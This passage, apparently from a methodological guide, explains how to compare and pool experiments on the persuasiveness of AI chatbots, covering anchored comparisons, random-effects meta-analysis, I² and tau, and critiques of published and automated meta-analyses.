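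Reweighting can only correct for characteristics that both studies measured. Chen, Kalla and Le compared the samples on ten of these, including views on guns, abortion and affirmative action, but not on participants' starting opinion of the minimum wage, which probably matters most for an advert about it.

Even a well-matched benchmark can therefore be several points out, though that doesn't make the unadjusted 9.7 a better one. Lin and colleagues' advert figures came from different years, survey companies and questions, so the error there could easily be larger, and in either direction.

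The same experiment also included its own benchmark, a human video. On immigration, the video had an effect of 13.5 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for the chatbots. This is better evidence that chatbots can outperform an advert than the comparison with Lin and colleagues' results, although it covers only one video on one issue.

### The same issue in two samples

The choice of participants can matter even when the issue and the AI models are nearly the same. Velez and colleagues tested open conversations about basic income and found an effect of 0.36 SD among the voters in their main experiment, but 0.56 SD (with DeepSeek) and 0.82 SD (with Claude) among participants recruited on Prolific for an earlier test.

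The size of the gap between the studies depends on which model is the right comparison for the voters' conversation. Compared with DeepSeek, the gap is 0.20 SD, with an interval from almost zero to 0.40, so chance could explain a good part of it. Compared with Claude, the gap is 0.46 SD, and chance is very unlikely to explain it. The intervals are calculated here from the published standard errors.

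A narrower spread of opinion on Prolific could explain part of the gap. The other possible explanations involve who the participants were and what they had been doing.

The voters may have been harder to persuade because they cared more about politics. Of those in the experiment, 83% had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of all registered voters in the three states. Lin and colleagues found smaller effects among politically involved people and larger ones among people who trust AI, though they hadn't planned to test either pattern. If Prolific users are more comfortable with AI than voters recruited by email, that would widen the gap.

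By the time of their open conversation, the voters had also spent about twelve weeks using the researchers' chatbot and answering a weekly question about basic income. Answering the same question repeatedly may have made their opinions firmer. They had been told at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them warier. Several months had also passed since the Prolific test.

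Having more supporters of basic income in the Prolific sample could not by itself explain its larger average effect. Supporters moved further than opponents, so a sample with more of them would show a larger effect. But supporters among the voters moved by only 0.42 SD, so even a Prolific sample made up entirely of people like them would not have reached 0.56 SD.

The voters were not necessarily a more realistic sample than the Prolific users. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Those who took part were willing to use an unfamiliar chatbot for months, and 51% were registered Democrats, compared with 39% of voters in those states. The 0.36 may be closer to the effect on an average voter, but nobody has measured that effect.

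To find the cause, researchers would have to run the same conversation on both groups in the same week, with the same model and questions, and report the results in scale points as well as standard deviations. They could also randomly assign some people to answer repeated questions beforehand.

### Testing persuaders in the same experiment

The best way to compare persuaders is to test them all in one experiment and assign participants to them at random. The participant pool, questions, control group and delay are then the same for every persuader, so none of these can explain why one did better.

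Companies release new models every few months, and nobody can test every old persuader again each time. It takes less work to include one fixed reference message, such as a particular advert, in every experiment. Researchers can then compare persuaders from different studies by how each did against that message. Medical statisticians call this an anchored indirect comparison.

Suppose the AI in the running example moves people by 10 points and a reference advert moves them by 5. In another study, with more stubborn participants, a different AI moves people by 6 points and the same advert moves them by 2. Comparing 10 with 6 would be misleading, because the second AI's participants were harder to persuade. But comparing each AI with the advert doesn't show which is better either. The first AI beats the advert by more points (5, compared with 4), while the second has the larger effect relative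 to the advert (three times as large, compared with twice).

Subtracting is right if the stubborn participants lower every message's effect by the same number of points. Dividing is right if they shrink every effect by the same proportion, as in the one-sixth example at the start of this section. With real people, researchers would need to test several messages in both samples to find out which correction is right.

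Comparing two persuaders through a reference group is also less precise than comparing them directly in the same experiment. With 400 people per group and an SD of 25 points, the difference between two persuaders in the same experiment has a standard error of 1.77 points. If each is in a separate experiment with its own reference group, the standard error is 2.5 points. Researchers would need twice as many people per group to bring it back down to 1.77.

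Chen, Kalla and Le's two experiments happened to share a reference, Grok 4. On the minimum wage, Claude's effect rose only slightly, from 15.9 percentage points with Sonnet 4 in August to 16.7 with Sonnet 4.5 in November, while its lead over Grok grew from 3.2 to 6.0 points (calculated here). This shows that comparing models with a reference can change how much they seem to have improved, but it doesn't prove that the newer Claude was more persuasive, because chance could explain the larger lead and the two experiments had different participants.

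A hosted AI model is a risky reference because its developer can change it without telling anyone. A recorded video or a fixed text would be safer, but even those can go out of date. An advert for a $15 minimum wage would mean something different after Congress passed one.

Chen, Kalla and Le left the human video out of their November experiment because, they reasoned, older models had already beaten it and good estimates of its effect were available. Estimating how far the newest models in their study outperform adverts therefore again means comparing results from two experiments, which used different rules for who heard which argument.

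A comparison within a single experiment can still be unfair in some ways. In August, participants had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds, and a conversation with a chatbot could last up to 500 seconds, while the immigration video lasted 43 seconds. Researchers could give both persuaders equal time, but a campaign might reasonably want to compare a normal advert with a normal conversation, and the two comparisons may give different results.

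One advert can't represent all adverts. Hewitt and colleagues found that common theories about what makes advertising persuasive were of limited use in predicting which adverts would work, so researchers can't reliably tell whether an advert is strong or typical by watching it. They could test several adverts, or use the winner of an earlier test, as a well-funded campaign would.

Finally, a shared experiment guarantees an audience for both the chatbot and the advert, so it can't show how many people would choose to listen to either. Lin and colleagues expect campaigns to find it very hard to get voters to talk to their chatbots, especially supporters of the other side, whose attitudes changed the most in the experiments.

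## Pooling studies in a meta-analysis

A meta-analysis averages the results of several studies, mainly to get a more precise estimate. If a trial compares an AI with human persuaders among 300 people, its 95% interval extends about 0.23 SD either side of the estimate, so it would usually fail to detect a difference of 0.1 SD between them. Pooling twelve such trials would narrow this margin to about 0.07 SD. But this assumes that all twelve estimate the same effect, and studies of AI persuasion often estimate different ones.

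### How the averaging works

Researchers first convert every result into one unit, usually Hedges' g, and calculate its standard error (SE). They then take a weighted average in which the more precise studies count for more. Here are four invented studies, of which A is the running example:

| Study | People per group | g | SE | Weight if the true effect is the same everywhere | Weight if true effects vary |
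|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.40 | 0.071 | 18% | 29% |
| B | 100 | 0.10 | 0.142 | 5% | 19% |
| C | 1,600 | 0.20 | 0.035 | 73% | 34% |
| D | 100 | 0.60 | 0.145 | 4% | 18% |

If the true effect is the same in every study, the best weight is 1 / SE². The average is then 0.25, and study C largely determines it. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes instead that true effects vary between studies, with an SD called τ (tau). The weight becomes:

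weight = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

Recruiting more people reduces a study's standard error (SE) but not the variation between studies (τ), so large studies lose much of their extra weight in a random-effects average. Here that average is 0.31, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.49.

To estimate τ, researchers check whether the results differ by more than chance would explain. They square each study's distance from the first average (0.25), divide it by SE², and add up the answers. With four studies, this total, called Q, would average about 3 if only chance were at work. Here it is 13.4. I² is the share of Q above the level that chance would produce:

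I² = (Q − (number of studies − 1)) / Q = 10.4 / 13.4 = 78%

The DerSimonian-Laird formula converts the same excess into a τ of 0.15. Many researchers now use restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which adjusts τ repeatedly until it best fits the results.

I² is the share of the variation between results that chance doesn't explain, so it rises when studies get bigger. People often misread it as the amount by which true effects differ. If all four studies had ten times as many people and the same g, I² would be 98%, while τ would rise only from 0.15 to 0.17.

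A prediction interval shows the variation more directly. It estimates where the true effect would fall in a new study of the same kind:

average ± multiplier × √(τ² + SE of the average²)

With the usual multiplier of 1.96, the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.65. But four studies give only a rough estimate of τ, so researchers often use a larger multiplier, here 4.3, which widens the interval to between −0.43 and 1.06. The average effect in this example is clearly positive, but the next study could easily find no effect.

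### Twelve comparisons of AI with human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, is a random-effects analysis of whether AI persuades better than humans do. The researchers searched five databases in May 2025 for papers with words such as "persuasion" in the title and found 112 different records. They read 49 in full and rejected 38 for design reasons, such as not properly comparing AI with humans. They dropped another four because statistics were missing and the papers' authors, when contacted, didn't provide enough information.

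That left seven papers, with 12 estimates and 17,422 participants. The researchers had to calculate every g themselves, and the estimates cover very different outcomes:

| Outcome | Estimates | What the AI produced |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude change | 4 | Political conversations (GPT-4, Claude) |
| Support for a policy | 3 | Single messages (GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4) |
| How effective a vaccination message seemed | 2 | Single messages (GPT-3) |
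| Agreement with propaganda | 1 | Single articles (GPT-3) |
| Intention to do something | 1 | Health stories (GPT-4) |
| Following the persuader's advice in a quiz | 1 | Conversations (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

The pooled g was 0.02, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093, and I² was 76%. The largest comparison had about 15 times as many participants as the smallest (4,511 against 300) but only about twice the weight (12% against 5.5%, calculated here from the sample sizes).

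This g measures the difference between AI and human persuaders, so it can be near zero even when AI persuades people. If a human and an AI each raised agreement in the running example from 40 to 50, each would have an effect of 0.40 SD, but g would be zero, just as it would be if neither had changed anyone's agreement.

Although AI and humans are about equally persuasive on average, either could be more persuasive in a particular study. Hölbling and colleagues don't report a prediction interval, but the sample sizes and I² imply a τ of about 0.10 and a prediction interval from about −0.21 to 0.26 (calculated here, assuming equal groups). On a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25, that interval runs from a 5-point advantage for humans to a 6-point advantage for AI.

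Egger's test checks whether small studies report systematically different effects from large ones, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The test was significant (p = 0.018), but a second method, which estimates how many studies are missing, estimated that none were. The researchers think the significant result probably reflects their small sample and the large differences between studies.

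### Six numbers fitted to seven papers

To find out why the results varied so much between studies (I² = 76%), Hölbling and colleagues tested three features: the AI model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. None made a significant difference on its own. Together in one statistical model, the three features explained 82% of the variation between studies, and the remaining I² fell to 36%. In that analysis, results for AI were 0.49 SD worse with single messages than with conversations, 0.22 SD worse on politics than on health, and 0.24 SD worse for Claude than for GPT-4. GPT-3 looked slightly worse than GPT-4 when the AI model was tested alone, but 0.22 SD better in the combined analysis.

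This model has five coefficients and an intercept, fitted to 12 estimates. The researchers warn that so many numbers for so few estimates may overfit the data, which means that the model describes accidents of these particular studies. The problem is even worse than the count of 12 suggests. According to the published list of studies, each of the seven papers has its own combination of model, topic and format. The six numbers are therefore fitted to what are effectively seven averages, and would explain most of the differences between those papers whatever had caused them. (The paper counts five conversational estimates in one place and four in another, so the analysis may have coded one differently.)

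The political conversations with Claude are most comparable to those with GPT-4, but the two papers differed in their human persuaders as well as their AI models. Claude competed with persuasive videos, while GPT-4 competed with ordinary participants in a timed debate. The meta-analysis therefore can't separate the effect of a weaker AI from that of a stronger human opponent. Chen, Kalla and Le later tested several chatbots side by side and found Claude models generally the most persuasive.

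The intercept of 0.44 is no safer to rely on, because it is the predicted AI lead for a conversation with GPT-4 about health, and none of the 12 estimates comes from such a conversation.

### Where the newer results fit

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2026 found that AI moved people further than every group of humans they tested. To compare those leads with the pooled g, we need an SD. The first ratings in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* had SDs of about 26 points, and the results of Velez and colleagues imply about 34 points on a 0–100 scale, because opinions on basic income were more divided. The conversions below are calculated here:

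| AI's lead over | Scale points | g if the SD is 26 (95% interval) | g if the SD is 34 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 4.6 | 0.18 (0.12 to 0.23) | 0.14 (0.09 to 0.18) |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 | 0.23 (0.17 to 0.29) | 0.17 (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Ordinary survey workers | 8.2 | 0.32 (0.26 to 0.37) | 0.24 (0.20 to 0.29) |

All six values are above 0.093, the top of the pooled confidence interval. That interval only describes the average of the older comparisons, so higher values in the newer experiments don't by themselves contradict the meta-analysis. The prediction interval, which reaches about 0.26, includes AI's lead over both groups of experts with either SD. The lead over ordinary survey workers falls outside it only if the SD is 26.

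Differences between the studies could explain why the newer leads are larger. The most recent model in the older pool was Claude 3.7, while the experts faced models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In seven of the 12 older estimates, the AI wrote a single message, so it couldn't answer objections or add facts over several replies. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited their AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead disappeared.

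Adding the new estimate of AI's lead over elite debaters to the 12 older estimates, with τ unchanged, would raise the pooled g only from 0.02 to about 0.04 (calculated here). Five of the older estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and they would keep the same weights as before. The pooled g therefore averages results from newer systems with results from older ones that nobody would choose to use today.

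An earlier meta-analysis, Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (2023), is even more clearly dated. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it for the finding that early AI systems were, on average, no more persuasive than human communicators. Hölbling and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, but neither average can establish how today's systems compare with people.

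### The same question, pooled twice

Researchers who pool studies have to decide which results to include, and those decisions can change the answer. Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynthesis*, built a system of AI agents that searches for papers, extracts the numbers and runs a meta-analysis. Two of the three researchers behind the original meta-analysis took part. They tested the system on the same question in July 2026. It took about half an hour, cost about $1.50, and gave this result:

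| | Original meta-analysis | Automated version |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 7 | 8 |
| Estimates | 12 | 20 |
| Pooled g | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 95% interval | −0.05 to 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.23 |
| I² | 76% | 88% |

Taherinezhad and colleagues call the two results broadly similar because they differ by only 0.12, and an earlier reanalysis project had accepted differences of up to 0.20. That tolerance is too generous here, because with an SD of 25, a g of 0.20 is 5 scale points, more than AI's lead over elite debaters. The automated pool also shows a statistically significant lead for AI, while the original pool gives no evidence of one.

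The list of included studies suggests several reasons. The original researchers took one outcome per experiment and preferred behaviour or intentions to ratings of how effective a message seemed. The automated version took three outcomes (perceived effectiveness, strength of argument, and attitude) from each of two vaccination experiments. Answers from the same people tend to be correlated, so treating them as independent evidence makes the interval too narrow. The automated version also accepted non-AI controls that weren't human-written messages. It included a study of which messages people prefer, though the lead researcher of the original meta-analysis judged that study irrelevant.

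It probably counted some experiments twice as well. The list contains two papers by Bai with almost the same title. Each has three experiments, and both sets use the same AI models and cover the same issues, including a smoking ban and an assault weapons ban. The papers look like an early draft and the published version of the same work. If so, six of the 20 estimates come from only three experiments.

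The pattern across topics also differs, although the two analyses cover largely the same literature. In the automated version, AI's lead was 0.18 in politics and −0.02 in health, whereas the original combined model gave a lower estimate for politics than for health.

### Conspiracy beliefs in nine trials

AI's average effect against a control group can be very different from its average advantage over humans. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction in conspiracy belief of 0.45 SD across nine trials. The figure comes from the AI Trials Observatory (Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg, November 2026), a review of randomized trials of how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. It is compatible with a g of 0.02 for AI against humans, because it measures how far AI conversations reduced belief, whether or not a human could have done the same.

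Velez and colleagues compare the Observatory's effect of 0.45 SD with the 0.034 SD effect of their covert chatbot. The gap is so large that the choice of SD can't explain it, but they don't say how the Observatory standardized its effect, so its size in scale points is unclear. An effect of 0.45 SD would be about 11 points with an SD of 25, which is typical of people with all kinds of opinions, but less than 7 points with an SD of 15, which is typical of people selected for believing a theory.

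The three trials by Costello and colleagues described earlier had published effects of 0.79 to 1.15, far above the average. Dividing their raw effects by an SD of 25 instead gives 0.49 to 0.67, much closer to the average. The Observatory may have used a larger SD than those papers did, or some of the nine trials may have had weaker effects.

The Observatory is a "living" review, which its creators plan to update as new trials appear. Updating keeps a review current, although it can't make unlike trials comparable. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a living meta-analysis of generative AI and mathematics learning, describes an ordinary meta-analysis that was published in November 2025 but relied on a search from a year earlier. That search had found only three relevant experiments in secondary schools.

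### Should unlike outcomes go into one average?

Supporters of broad pooling can argue that without a meta-analysis, people tend to quote whichever experiment suits them. A systematic search also finds the results that don't suit them, and readers can see from a high I² that the studies disagree, which they might otherwise miss. Twelve varied comparisons can still teach readers something about whether AI messages have usually been more persuasive than human ones.

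The objection to pooling unlike outcomes is that their average may not describe any of them. Suppose people rate AI's messages as 0.30 SD more effective than humans' messages, but both change beliefs equally. Averaging one study of each outcome gives an AI advantage of 0.15 SD. With three studies of ratings and one of beliefs, the average is about 0.23 SD, although the AI hasn't become more persuasive. The average therefore depends on which outcome researchers find easiest to measure.

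If effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour are uncorrelated, their average is a poor guide to either, and this is a realistic worry. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied actions such as signing petitions and donating money. Later work by Hackenburg and colleagues on expert persuaders cites that paper for the finding that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. Conversations full of information, which work well on attitudes, were less effective at getting people to act.

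The random-effects model doesn't solve this problem, because it allows true effects to differ but still treats them as draws from one population of similar studies. It is hard to say what population contains both studies of quiz advice and ratings of vaccination messages, or what would count as a "new study of the same kind". The objection seems stronger than the defence when the single average is presented as the main result, and weaker when researchers pool studies mainly to show how much the results vary.

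### Better ways to pool

The simplest remedy is to pool each outcome and each comparison separately, so that AI against a neutral chat, AI against a human, and a new AI against an older one each get their own average. The pools then become very small. In Hölbling and colleagues' data, the largest set with the same outcome and format is four political conversations, which come from two papers with very different human persuaders. With so few estimates, listing the results is more informative than averaging them.

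Researchers can also share the data on individual participants. They can then apply the same exclusions, adjustment for first ratings and cut-off to every study, instead of converting the results each paper reported. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues combined the records of 2,594 people from three conspiracy experiments to test whether the AI's effect depended on how much participants trusted AI. They compared each treated group only with the control group from its own experiment, and measured each person's trust relative to the average in that experiment. If they had simply merged all the records, a difference between two samples could have looked like an effect of trust.

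If individual data aren't available, researchers can at least divide every effect by a common SD. Suppose two trials, each with 400 people per group, both find an effect of 10 scale points. One recruited people with all kinds of opinions and has an SD of 25, while the other recruited only people on one side of the issue and has an SD of 15. Their standardized effects are 0.40 and 0.67, and I² is 85%, although the message moved people equally far. Dividing both effects by 25 gives 0.40 for each and an I² of zero. Since every result is divided by the same number, researchers could just as well pool the effects in scale points and report the SD once.

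The real effect can differ between studies even when they use the same scale and nearly the same procedure. Costello and colleagues' two experiments from 2024 used the same 0–100 question and nearly the same conversation, and found effects of 16.8 and 12.3 points. Pooling them in scale points gives an I² of about 82% and a τ of about 3 points (calculated here from the figures before the correction). Both estimates are very uncertain because they come from only two experiments.
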